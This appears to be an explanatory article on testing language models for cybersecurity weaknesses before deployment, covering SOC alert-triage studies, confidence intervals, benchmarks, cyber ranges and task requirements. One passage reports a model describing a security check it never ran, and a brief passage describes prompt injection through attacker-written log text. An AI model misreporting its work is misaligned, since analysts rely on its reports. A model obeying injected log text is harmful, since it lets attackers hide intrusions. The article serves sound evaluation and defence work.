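# Testing language models for weaknesses in cybersecurity work before deployment

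## What testing for weaknesses means in cybersecurity

Testing a language model for weaknesses means finding out, before anyone relies on it, which tasks it does badly and how badly. A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text or computer code. Security teams use them to read logs, sort warnings and look for flaws in software. Attackers can use the same models, so the people who run the tests (evaluators) try to tell defenders where a model will fail, and developers and governments how much it could help an attacker.

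A defender's first problem is usually the number of alerts. A company employs a few analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems, sorts alerts and responds to incidents. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of them. The company would like a model to do the first sort, closing the harmless alerts and passing the suspicious ones to a person. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm in roughly this position, which has to ask how reliable models are at this work, where they fail, and how to design an assistant when new models keep arriving. A model's general reputation for being good at security doesn't answer these questions. To learn which alerts the model will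 get wrong, the company has to test it on alerts whose true answer is already known.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to the one this company needs. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through ordinary monitoring software and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 from an attack and 1,022 from routine activity. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding records, and had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the model's work, from a single quick pass to repeated self-checking. The best of the five dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

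The misses followed a pattern that a company can act on. In one of the five set-ups, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The model tended to treat an empty search as a sign that there was no attack, when it shows only that this particular search found nothing.

### Two ways of being wrong

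Each of those 91 dismissals is a false negative, an attack that the system treats as harmless. A false positive is a harmless event that the system treats as an attack. For example, an employee's mail program might reconnect seven times in three minutes, and the system reports a stolen account.

Combining the two kinds of error in one accuracy figure hides how often each occurs. The scores that Tsegai and colleagues publish for their best set-up imply one false positive among the 1,022 harmless alerts and an overall accuracy of about 93%. A program that dismissed every alert unread would have scored 82%, so 93% is less impressive than it sounds.

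The errors also have different consequences. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that investigate security incidents, points out that a missed attack lets the intruder keep access, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. False alarms still matter, because the company set out to save that time. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a trial in which GPT-5-mini was the strongest model at recognising malicious cases but labelled every benign case "uncertain". In production, a person would still have had to review every false alarm.

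Any error rate measured on a sample needs a confidence interval, a range around the measured rate that accounts for random variation in which cases were sampled. Evaluators usually compute it so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if the test were repeated many times. For 91 misses in 225, the range is about 34% to 47%. Small samples give much wider ranges. The sample held only three alerts from one phase of the attack, and an improved system that the researchers built later missed all three. By the same formula, its true miss rate on such alerts could be anywhere from 44% to 100%, and the researchers sensibly draw no conclusion from the result. The interval doesn't account for other sources of error, such as the company's own network being quite unlike the recorded one.

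### The model and the system around it

A model, such as GPT-4.1, is the trained network on its own. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data access and human users. For example, a system might consist of GPT-4.1, a log search, a rule for when to escalate, and the analyst who receives what the model escalates. If this system missed 40% of attacks in a test, it would be wrong to conclude that "GPT-4.1 misses 40% of attacks".

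Tsegai and colleagues kept the same model but rebuilt the system around it. One component gathers evidence and makes a decision, a second challenges that decision without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final ruling, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Missed attack alerts fell from 91 to 7, or 3.1% of attack alerts. However, analysts had to look at 18.4% of all alerts, up from between 8.5% and 14.0% with the earlier set-ups, and the cost rose to about 11 cents an alert, compared with under 2 cents for the cheapest set-up. The researchers had adjusted the system's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, but the system still caught 19 of 20 attack alerts on a second recording with different attack activity. The results also depend on the choice of model. When the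 researchers tested other models in the same structure on a subset of 300 alerts, one caught 9% of the attacks and another caught 93%.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its miss rate is no guide to current models, but newer models have the same problem. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's infrastructure and used newer models, including Gemini 4. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also discarded 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added a fixed policy that decided in advance which alerts the model could close and sent the riskiest straight to analysts. Under that policy, the model lost none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement in three simulated environments, but it lost four attacks in three new ones. The whole pipeline still found only 61% and 57% of the attacks, and 17% when it had not been tuned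 on the attack types. Restricting the model reduced the number of attacks it lost, but the detectors that feed it also had weaknesses. Canale treats even the good results as best cases because the simulation assumes ideal logging.

This is why a researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which wrote a paper on such tests with OpenAI, wants evaluators to move to testing "the larger system that contains the model" (Carnegie Mellon University, *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*).

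During a test, that system includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold runs the model's commands and feeds back the output. The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical assets in 3 networks with the best earlier scaffold and in 37 with a purpose-built one.

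### Benchmarks, puzzles and ranges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models or to test one against a requirement. The 1,247 alerts with their hidden labels are one. (Usage varies: some bodies call the set of tasks an "evaluation" and keep "benchmark" for other purposes or drop it.)

Tests of attacking skill often use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security puzzles that the model solves by recovering a hidden string. Scoring is automatic because the submitted string either matches or it doesn't. The benchmark Cybench, for example, consists of 40 such puzzles from four human competitions and scores each one 1 or 0. Yan notes that a model that finds the flaw but fails at the last step gets the same zero as a model that found nothing. Some benchmarks therefore give partial credit for the stages along the way, which helps testers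 looking for weaknesses see where the model stopped.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which reaching a goal, such as taking over a mock company's whole network from one compromised computer, takes many linked steps. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, moved towards ranges because CTF puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. Models can progress at different rates on puzzles and ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model continued to improve on CTF tasks and improved significantly on multi-step simulations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles and was the first to complete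 a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later completed one of AISI's two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

### Capability and risk

All of these tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do, not risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines risk in the usual way, as the likelihood of a harm together with its severity, and notes that developers commonly use capability as a proxy for it.

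Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to substituting a benchmark for a risk assessment. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and works out the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate. The rest depends on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them hit more targets, spares them years of training, or helps them past existing defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new, and how many more people can now attempt it.

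Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Writing the emails may never have been what limited phishers. One year of complaint figures is weak evidence, and the authors acknowledge that adoption may be slow. Their main point doesn't depend on those figures, because test scores don't measure what attackers will choose to do.

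A model that succeeds in a test may pose less risk in practice if the test leaves out defenses that real systems have. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder also notes. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws that Yan describes, Claude Mythos succeeded on 157, but on only 45 once the testers turned on standard protections.

Developers still use capability as the trigger for protective measures because they can measure it before release, whereas attackers' behaviour shows up only afterwards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the capability thresholds for these measures at the level where access to a model would significantly help someone cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The choice of threshold therefore takes likelihood and severity into account, but outsiders may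 not be able to check how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework it reviews for giving minimal detail on this.

### Two kinds of gap

A capability gap is the difference between the performance a task requires and the performance measured. Everything turns on whose task it is.

The company with too many alerts bases its requirement on the work its analysts do now. Jajodia and colleagues hold models to the standard of a junior analyst. *SIR-Bench* reports that more experienced analysts catch about 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. If the company requires 85% of real attacks to be caught, the best of the first five set-ups falls 25 points short at 60%, while the rebuilt system meets the requirement on that measure at 97%. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different test sets. A shortfall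 of this kind endangers the company because it believes the alert has been checked while the attack continues.

The other requirement is what an attacker would need. If a model falls short of it, the developer may offer that as reassurance, which the field calls an inability argument. Suppose a model finds 5 of 100 known flaws in a body of code. A firm that used it to check this code would ship the other 95, but a developer asking whether criminals could use the model to find flaws has reason to be pleased with the same score.

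The two readers should also worry about opposite errors in the test. The danger for a defender is a test that overstates what the system can do, so a defender needs the system tested as it will actually run. Someone assessing misuse should worry more that the test understates the system's abilities, and so needs elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's result of 3 networks out of 40 would have been falsely reassuring, because the model did better with a better scaffold.

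Attackers and defenders need different success rates. A defensive tool that worked 3 times in 10 would be close to useless for most purposes, but an attacker who can try again may find that rate good enough. On a real network, however, the seven failures might set off alarms, which the test ranges did not have.

### Who runs the tests

Model developers test to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Government institutes test to advise on policy and to check developers' claims independently. AISI does this in Britain, and in the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates leading models. Both countries belong to a ten-member network of governments that publishes shared testing advice. Private testing firms such as Irregular work for both developers and governments. The arrangements are still unsettled.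 For example, US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

Organisations that deploy models have the narrowest question to answer, often with the least help. They must decide whether to use a given system, which alerts to use it on, and which of its decisions a person has to approve. Public rankings are a poor guide to these decisions. Elastic, which sells security software, built its own test around alert handling because a model can top every public benchmark and still report that a malicious file is clean, describing a check it never ran. Elastic has an interest in its own test, but this failure is possible and a general ranking could miss it.

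NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, addresses deployers, developers and outside evaluators together and divides the work into choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) likewise tells evaluators to settle what they are evaluating for before they run anything. For weakness testing in security, the full order is:

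1. State what the system is for, and derive from that the tasks to test.
2. Choose benchmarks and check what they really measure.
3. Run the tests and find out why the model failed.
4. Judge how much weight any single reported failure can bear.
5. Measure the gap against the requirement and set the limits of deployment.
6. Where misuse is the concern, decide whether the weakness supports a claim of low risk.
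7. Decide how long the finding will hold, and when to test again.

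## Setting out the system's purpose and deriving the tasks to test

At the company with too many alerts, analysts read commands, search logs, judge how serious an incident is and write reports. A model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly. Before the company looks at any benchmark, it has to write down what the assistant is for and work out which tasks that involves.

### Why the tasks have to match the job

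Sophos, which sells security software and runs a SOC for its customers, tested 14 models in 2024 and found large differences in performance between tasks. *Benchmarking the Security Capabilities of Large Language Models* describes three tasks. In one, the model had to turn an analyst's plain-English question, such as which processes a certain user ran on a certain server, into a database query. GPT-4 got 88% of 100 questions right, and three other models got 85%. In another, the models summarised 310 real incidents according to a template. GPT-4 also did best on this task, but Sophos points out that it had an unfair advantage because it had drafted the reference summaries. In the last task, the models rated the severity of more than 3,300 real cases on a five-level scale. No model reached 30%, and Sophos judged that none did better than random guessing.

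A company that had run only the query test might have picked GPT-4 and let it decide which incidents its analysts saw first. CodeLlama-34B, a model built for programming, scored 85% on the queries, but its incident summaries were unusable because it copied the raw data back and made some of it up.

Some of the failures on severity may reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. The correct answers were the ratings that Sophos' own SOC had settled on, and severity ratings depend partly on each organisation's conventions. A short definition of "High" doesn't show how Sophos applies the rating. If missing information caused some of the failures, the remedy would be different, but a customer who had relied on the model's ratings would still have been misled.

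Those models are long out of date, but later tests found the same unevenness. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelLABS, a security vendor's research arm, describes it in a review of four benchmarks. In a Microsoft test that required models to link searches over 44 days of simulated logs, the best model scored 0.368 out of 1. In a Meta test, models correctly answered roughly half of the questions about threat reports but fewer than 30% of those about malware. On another benchmark, models systematically misjudged the severity of software flaws. Current models would probably score higher on all of these, but GPT-5-mini's trouble with benign cases suggests that newer models are uneven too.

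### The SEI and OpenAI recommendations

The most complete advice on matching tests to jobs is in *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, a 2024 white paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute by Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Samuel Perl, with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI.

They were reacting to a habit of testing models with exam questions. According to Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-3.5 Turbo had already done very well on a common exam for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Perl accepted that a model might know a lot, but asked, "does it know how to deploy it correctly in the right order"?

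The paper proposes testing models on the same three kinds of knowledge as a human professional:

- Theoretical knowledge is textbook information, such as what a certain Windows command does.
- Practical knowledge is the ability to solve a self-contained problem, such as working out what the command did in a given log extract.
- Applied knowledge is the ability to reach a broader goal in an open-ended situation. The analyst receives an alert about the command, has the company's logs to search, and must decide whether someone has broken in.

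A model can pass at the theoretical level and fail at the applied level, because an open-ended task requires it to find the relevant log lines itself.

The SEI's own summary, which OODAloop reproduces, groups the paper's 14 recommendations under four heads.

| Head | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Define the real-world task | Consider how humans do it. Be cautious with existing datasets. Define the task by its intended use. |
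| Represent the task appropriately | Choose a suitable scope. Build the infrastructure the test needs. Give the model the aids that people have on the job. Leave out the simplifications that human exams allow. |
| Make the evaluation robust | Decide on the grading in advance. Vary the wording and details of the inputs. Watch for test material in the training data. |
| Frame the results appropriately | Don't overgeneralise. Estimate the best and worst cases. Test several current models, or qualify the claim. State whether the test concerns capability or risk. |

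Starting from how humans do the task changes what gets tested. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes how an analyst usually handles an alert. The analyst quickly assesses whether it is relevant, looks for related signals, gathers context, weighs the evidence that someone has broken in, and decides whether to escalate. A system can go wrong at any of the four steps before that decision, and a test that scores only the decision won't reveal which step failed.

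Existing datasets can skew which tasks evaluators test. Exam questions and lists of known software flaws are public and easy to score. Records of real investigations are harder to get because they contain companies' confidential data. An evaluator who starts from the available data will therefore tend to test textbook knowledge, whatever the system is for.

Intended use is largely a choice between autonomy, where the system acts alone, and human-machine teaming, where it helps a person who decides. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* recruited 18 security analysts at Google and compared summaries of 50 real incidents written by people, by a model alone, and by the two together. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the model's unaided summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors, while the joint ones could save analysts effort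 and were more readable and consistent. The same model could therefore be suitable for helping an analyst draft summaries but not for issuing them on its own.

Adding a person doesn't by itself make the system safe. An omission is hard to catch because every sentence in the draft may be true. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 SOC practitioners, identifies over-reliance on the model as a central concern. If the purpose is teaming, the test has to include the people. For example, an evaluator could remove a critical fact from some drafts and count how often analysts notice.

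A narrow subtask shouldn't stand in for the whole job. Subtasks are easier to measure, but success at them doesn't always carry over. The SEI gives the example of a model that can find flaws in a single function of a program but may not be good at finding them in a live web application, whose source code it may not be able to read. Errors can also accumulate across steps. A model that gets each step of a five-step investigation right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 59% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a good system may recover from an early mistake, so the true figure could be well above or below 59%. Measuring it requires a test of the whole investigation.

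The two recommendations about human conditions have opposite effects on a test's difficulty. An analyst at work can look things up and rerun a search, so a test that forbids this is harder than the job. But a test copied from an exam for people is easier than the job, because those exams usually leave out the mess of a real network.

Setting the required score before testing helps keep it tied to the system's purpose. A company that has already seen a score of 80% will be tempted to decide that 80% was what it needed.

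Parts of the paper are out of date. It said in 2024 that the tools for generating enough realistic scenarios, and for letting a model interact with them, did not exist. Cyber ranges and replayed alerts have since filled some of that gap. The paper also predicted that models would support human operators rather than work on their own, and some companies now want them to do more than that. The advice on defining the task still holds despite these changes, and it matters more when a system acts alone.

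### Writing down the purpose

A useful statement of purpose covers the users, the inputs, the tools, the system's authority and its supervision. The company's might read as follows:

> The assistant works for six analysts, most of them junior. It receives every alert as the monitoring software produces it. It can search 90 days of logs but can't change anything. It may close alerts about ordinary staff laptops and accounts, but it must pass on anything that involves a server or an administrator's account, with a short note. An analyst reads every note and rechecks one in twenty of the alerts the assistant closed.

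Each of these details affects the test. Junior analysts may not spot a wrong explanation, so the company should test explanations separately. The inputs are raw alerts, so the test should use raw alerts too, rather than tidy paragraphs written for a benchmark. The assistant can search logs, so it should be able to search them in the test. And because it can close alerts, the company has to measure how many real attacks it dismisses by mistake.

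Writing down how the assistant will be supervised can show that the supervision is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the assistant wrongly closes ten attack alerts in a month. If an analyst rechecks one in twenty closed alerts, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is rechecked is about 40%. The company can't count on the rechecks to reveal a problem quickly, so it has to rely more on testing before deployment.

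The system's purpose also sets limits unrelated to a model's skill. In *Language Models in Cybersecurity*, Schmidt, Kaiser and Spiekermann profile seven security tasks by eight requirements, including speed, input size and the presence of personal data. A company that can't send employee data to an outside provider may have to run a smaller model on its own machines, and then it needn't test the larger ones. A company should fill in its own profile, because the published ones are debatable. For example, they don't mark trustworthiness as a requirement for incident response or anomaly detection, which is hard to accept for an assistant that can close alerts.

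### A checklist of tasks

People forget parts of their own work when they list it from memory, so a checklist helps. The NICE framework, which NIST publishes to help employers describe security jobs, works well for this. *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* (Petersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) builds it from short statements of tasks and of the knowledge and skills that support them. NIST (2025) counts 942 tasks, 631 knowledge statements and 538 skills across 41 work roles.

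The role closest to the company's analysts is Defensive Cybersecurity, for which the reference sheet *NICE Framework v2.2.0* lists 43 tasks, 124 knowledge statements and 38 skills. These proportions help explain why quizzes are so common and so misleading. Knowledge statements are easy to turn into exam questions, and there are nearly three for every task, but an evaluator could cover all 124 without testing any of the work.

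Several tasks fit the assistant directly. One is to validate intrusion detection system alerts, which CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, lists under both Defensive Cybersecurity and Digital Forensics (*Validate intrusion detection system alerts*). The fuller wording in an older version of the list, still on the DoD Cyber Exchange, has the analyst receive alerts from various sources and determine their possible causes. The incident-response tasks that Cyber Ireland reproduces include judging an incident's scope, urgency and potential impact, correlating intrusions, and keeping a record of each incident.

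The company would go through the 43 tasks, strike out those that its statement of purpose excludes, and check whether the rest include any it had overlooked. It is likely to have overlooked correlating intrusions, because people do this half-consciously, by remembering the morning's odd login when a second alert arrives in the afternoon. An assistant that receives one alert at a time has no record of earlier alerts unless someone builds one in.

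NICE has limits as a checklist for AI systems. Petersen and colleagues note that organisations have some tasks peculiar to their setting, such as securely deploying large energy systems, so the list will never be complete. The list also changes, so a company should record which version it used. NIST keeps the statements separate from the main document so that it can update them, and it has removed two categories of roles, which NICE says are now in the Defense Department's framework. The bigger limitation is that NIST wrote the list for people, and some language models do things that no employer needs to tell an analyst not to do, such as reporting checks they never ran.

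A task statement doesn't specify how well someone must do the task or what happens if they fail. Some job descriptions do include the consequences of error. TECHNATION's *Cybersecurity Operations Analyst* (2020), a Canadian profile based on NICE, has one entry for the whole job, which says that errors could cause catastrophic failure of the organisation's IT and data systems. For testing, the company needs an entry for each task, because missing an intruder is much more serious than writing a clumsy sentence in a report.

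### What analysts ask of language models

A list of what analysts do may still miss what they will use the assistant for. The best evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. They had volunteered and could ask anything, as long as they didn't submit confidential data.

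The largest group of queries, 31%, was about commands, typically asking what a given command does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% were about code and scripts. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts preferred to get evidence from the model and make the decisions themselves.

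The data don't fully support that conclusion. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and the analysts couldn't give it customers' confidential details. An analyst who can paste in only a single command has little reason to ask whether the company is under attack, because the answer depends on everything else on the network. The 4% therefore reflects requests to a chatbot that lacked the evidence, and an assistant that can search logs may get quite different ones.

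However, other evidence supports the preference. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, most practitioners valued models for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising, and a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The interviews recorded opinions rather than behaviour, so their agreement with the query logs is more convincing than a second set of logs from the same company would be.

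The logs have other weaknesses. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, although the top two tasks stayed the same when that analyst was excluded. The researchers also had no measure of whether GPT-4's answers were right or helped anyone. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cautions that the study is an unreplicated preprint from a single organisation. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that led the work, plans a follow-up with two years of data.

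The main lesson for the company is that explaining commands belongs on the list as a separate task, even though it looks less important than the verdict. If an analyst asks what a command does and then decides for herself, a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong decision, which will be recorded only as a human's. Wrong answers may also drive users away. One eSentire analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, though the researchers can't be sure that the errors were the reason.

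Singh and colleagues matched 93% of the queries to at least one NICE statement. This only mildly supports using the framework as a checklist, because most questions about computer security will match at least one of its roughly two thousand statements.

### Setting a level for each task

There are two obvious ways to set a required level, and the company should try both because they can disagree.

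A team can start from what its analysts achieve now. *SIR-Bench* puts the share of real attacks that experienced analysts catch at 85–90%, but this covers only the alerts they investigate. If a team investigates half of its alerts and catches 85% of the attacks among them, it could be catching as few as 43% of all attacks. The true figure is probably higher, since analysts pick the most worrying alerts first. An assistant that reads every alert and catches 70% of attacks might still be an improvement, even though it is worse than an analyst on any single alert.

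The other way is to start from costs. Closing an alert saves the cost of checking it, *c*, but risks the loss from a missed attack, *L*. Closing alerts pays off overall if the share of attacks among the closed alerts is below *c*/*L*. If a check costs $25 and a missed attack costs $250,000 on average, that share has to stay below 1 in 10,000. Suppose 3,000 alerts a day fall within the assistant's authority, three of them from attacks, and the assistant closes 70% of the harmless ones, or about 2,100. It can then miss at most about 0.2 of the three attack alerts a day on average, so it must catch at least 93% of them.

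These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes analysts never miss anything. The required catch rate also depends heavily on the assumed loss. If a missed attack costs $50,000 instead, the rate falls to 65%. Few companies know their loss from a missed attack to within a factor of five, so the company should write its assumption next to the requirement, where someone can challenge it.

### The assistant's task list

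The table below lists the tasks and their required levels. The levels are again only examples. The last column shows whether a certification-style quiz of multiple-choice questions on security knowledge would test each task.

| Task | Required level | Cost of an error | Would a quiz test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a command or script | A senior analyst finds nothing misleading in 95% of explanations | A junior analyst decides on a false basis | Mostly |
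| Choose and write log searches | For 90% of alerts, the searches find the records a senior analyst would want | The assistant decides without the key evidence | Only the query language |
| Interpret search results, including empty ones | In 100 test cases with empty searches, it never treats the lack of results as proof of safety | A real attack looks harmless | **No** |
| Close or escalate the alert | It escalates 93% of attack alerts and closes 70% of harmless ones | An intruder keeps access, or an analyst wastes a few minutes | **No** |
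| Rate severity | It is within one level of the senior analyst's rating in 95% of cases | An urgent incident waits in the queue | Only the definitions |
| Link alerts from the same incident | In a replayed attack, it connects 80% of the related alerts | Each alert looks trivial by itself | **No** |
| Write the note for the analyst | Every statement matches a record, and 95% of notes omit nothing critical | The investigation starts from wrong facts | **No** |
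| Stay within its authority | It makes no forbidden closure in 500 test cases | The assistant closes an alert that a person had to see | **No** |

The quiz misses five of the eight tasks and covers only the easier part of two others, largely because of its format. As SentinelLABS points out, a multiple-choice question assumes that someone has already asked the right question and gathered the relevant evidence. In a SOC, much of the difficulty is deciding what to look for. A quiz also rarely gives credit for "I don't know yet", which may well be the right answer for an ambiguous alert.

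The last row has no real equivalent in a list of human tasks. Attackers can influence what appears in a log, for instance through the subject line of an email, and a model that reads the log may treat that text as an instruction. Evaluators call this prompt injection, and SentinelLABS notes that it succeeded a significant fraction of the time in Meta's tests. The 500 cases should therefore include alerts that contain misleading text, as well as ordinary ones that fall outside the assistant's authority.

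Eight separate tests don't fully test the job, because a real shift has a queue, interruptions and alerts that turn out to be connected. None of the benchmarks SentinelLABS reviewed measured the time taken to detect or contain an attack. The company should also replay at least one full day of alerts through the whole system, with analysts receiving its output, and record how long it takes before a person looks at each real attack.

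### Whether general ability makes this unnecessary

All of this takes work, and a sceptical manager might reasonably suggest buying the model with the best general scores instead, since models that score well in general tend to do well at most tasks. In the Sophos tests, GPT-4 and Claude v2, two of the strongest general models of their day, did best across all the tasks. A task-specific test also costs money and goes out of date, while general scores are free.

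General scores mostly help with ranking systems, but the company needs to know whether a system meets its requirement. A buyer relying on GPT-4's reputation would have correctly expected it to do better than most, but would not have known that it could write 88% of the queries and had no useful ability to rate severity.

Even the ranking of models is not fully reliable. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 345 points of security knowledge. The best one scored 85.42% overall, but each model had its own gaps, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, and different models suited different job roles. SentinelLABS reports that in Meta's test, models that spend extra time reasoning gained less from it than they do in mathematics and coding.

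Tsegai and colleagues used the same model throughout and found that the share of missed attacks ranged from 3.1% to 70.2%, depending on the system around it. A general score can't predict such a difference.

Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones now outperform, and the gaps between tasks may narrow as models improve. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that researchers can't easily predict which tasks a model will be able to do. Most of this testing would become hard to justify if someone showed that general scores predicted error rates on tasks like the eight above to within a few percentage points, across different companies and set-ups.

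Until then, general scores are best used to draw up a shortlist. The company can also save effort where errors do little harm. If analysts will read and correct every note anyway, a week of ordinary use may be enough to judge the assistant's prose. The company shouldn't take the same shortcut with decisions to close alerts, because analysts may never look again at an alert closed by mistake.

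## Choosing benchmarks and checking what they measure

The company now has eight tasks and a required level for each. Before writing its own tests, it should look at published benchmarks, because a good one comes with checked answers and scores for many models. There are many security benchmarks, but their names are a poor guide to what they test.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. It found that problems in defining the ability, choosing the tasks and scoring the answers often undermined the conclusions drawn from the results.

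Evaluators can catch many of these problems by reading twenty or so of the tasks with their answers and by working out what a program with no skill would score.

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) applies the second check to one of its own tests, which is meant to measure whether a model can repair code. The model rewrites a function that has a known security flaw, and the score depends on how closely the new code resembles the official repair. Most repairs change very little, so the researchers also scored a program that returned the flawed code unchanged. It got 83.24 out of 100, while the best language model got 80.18. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can repair code. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that future work find a different measure.

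### Knowledge questions

Quizzes are the cheapest tests to run. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions like those in professional certification exams: 200 on Cisco's networking certificates, 141 on Fortinet's security products, 43 on the security of industrial equipment in general, and 53 on IEC 62443, an international standard for securing such equipment. To answer a question correctly, a model has to pick every correct option and no wrong one. The pass mark is 80%, which is typical of the human exams.

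The leading models passed Cisco's questions, and many passed the general industrial ones. None came close to passing Fortinet's, where the best score was 62.4%. Those questions are mostly about procedure, such as how to configure a particular product, and the researchers suspect that training data contains little text of this kind. A company with Fortinet firewalls could use this result by not letting the assistant advise on how to set them up.

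Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to pass the IEC 62443 test. It answered 43 of 53 questions correctly (81%), and 42 would have been a fail. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 89%, so the result is too imprecise to show whether the model's true accuracy is above the pass mark. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower, which may be a real decline or chance.

A quiz tests only theoretical knowledge, one of the three kinds in the SEI paper, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't know what a command does will probably explain it wrongly to an analyst.

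A quiz can more usefully test whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, has six datasets about industrial control systems. One has 466 true-or-false statements about newly published software flaws, along with the official descriptions, and another has the same statements without the descriptions. The flaws were too recent to be in the models' training data, so without a description the right response was to decline to answer.

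Without the descriptions, ChatGPT-4 declined to answer 87.9% of the time and ChatGPT-3.5 only 8.4%. When given the descriptions, they answered 87.6% and 78.3% of the questions correctly. On the 2,036 questions that tested recall from public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses, all seven models scored between about 78% and 90%. A buyer who looked only at recall would have missed the difference in how often the models declined, which was by far the biggest difference between them. The models are long out of date, but the test design is worth copying because an assistant that guesses without evidence will also tend to misinterpret a search that returns no results.

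### Investigating incidents

CyberSOCEval, part of a test suite from Meta, asks multiple-choice questions about evidence it gives the model. The evidence is either a log of what a malicious program did when someone ran it in isolation or one of 45 reports about attackers, and a question may have several right answers. SentinelLABS points out that the benchmark includes confidence intervals and the score that random guessing would get, so a user can tell whether a low score is better than chance. Because the model is given the evidence, the benchmark can show that it misreads evidence but not whether it would have found the evidence itself.

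SIABench, a benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, requires the model to collect evidence itself. The model receives files from an incident, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and examines them with the usual command-line tools. The benchmark has 229 questions across 25 incidents, and a model fully solves an incident only if it answers every question about it correctly. The best of the 11 models tested fully solved 8 incidents. On incidents that required analysing a computer's memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 87% of the questions correctly when the incident was easy and 33% when it was hard.

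The incidents come from websites that train junior analysts, and many of the original questions gave away part of the answer. One question was which address was responsible for the port scan (a sweep of a network for ways in), which revealed that there had been a scan. The researchers changed it to whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, where it came from. They made similar changes throughout because working analysts don't get such hints. The new wording still points the model towards port scans, so the test remains easier than the job in this respect.

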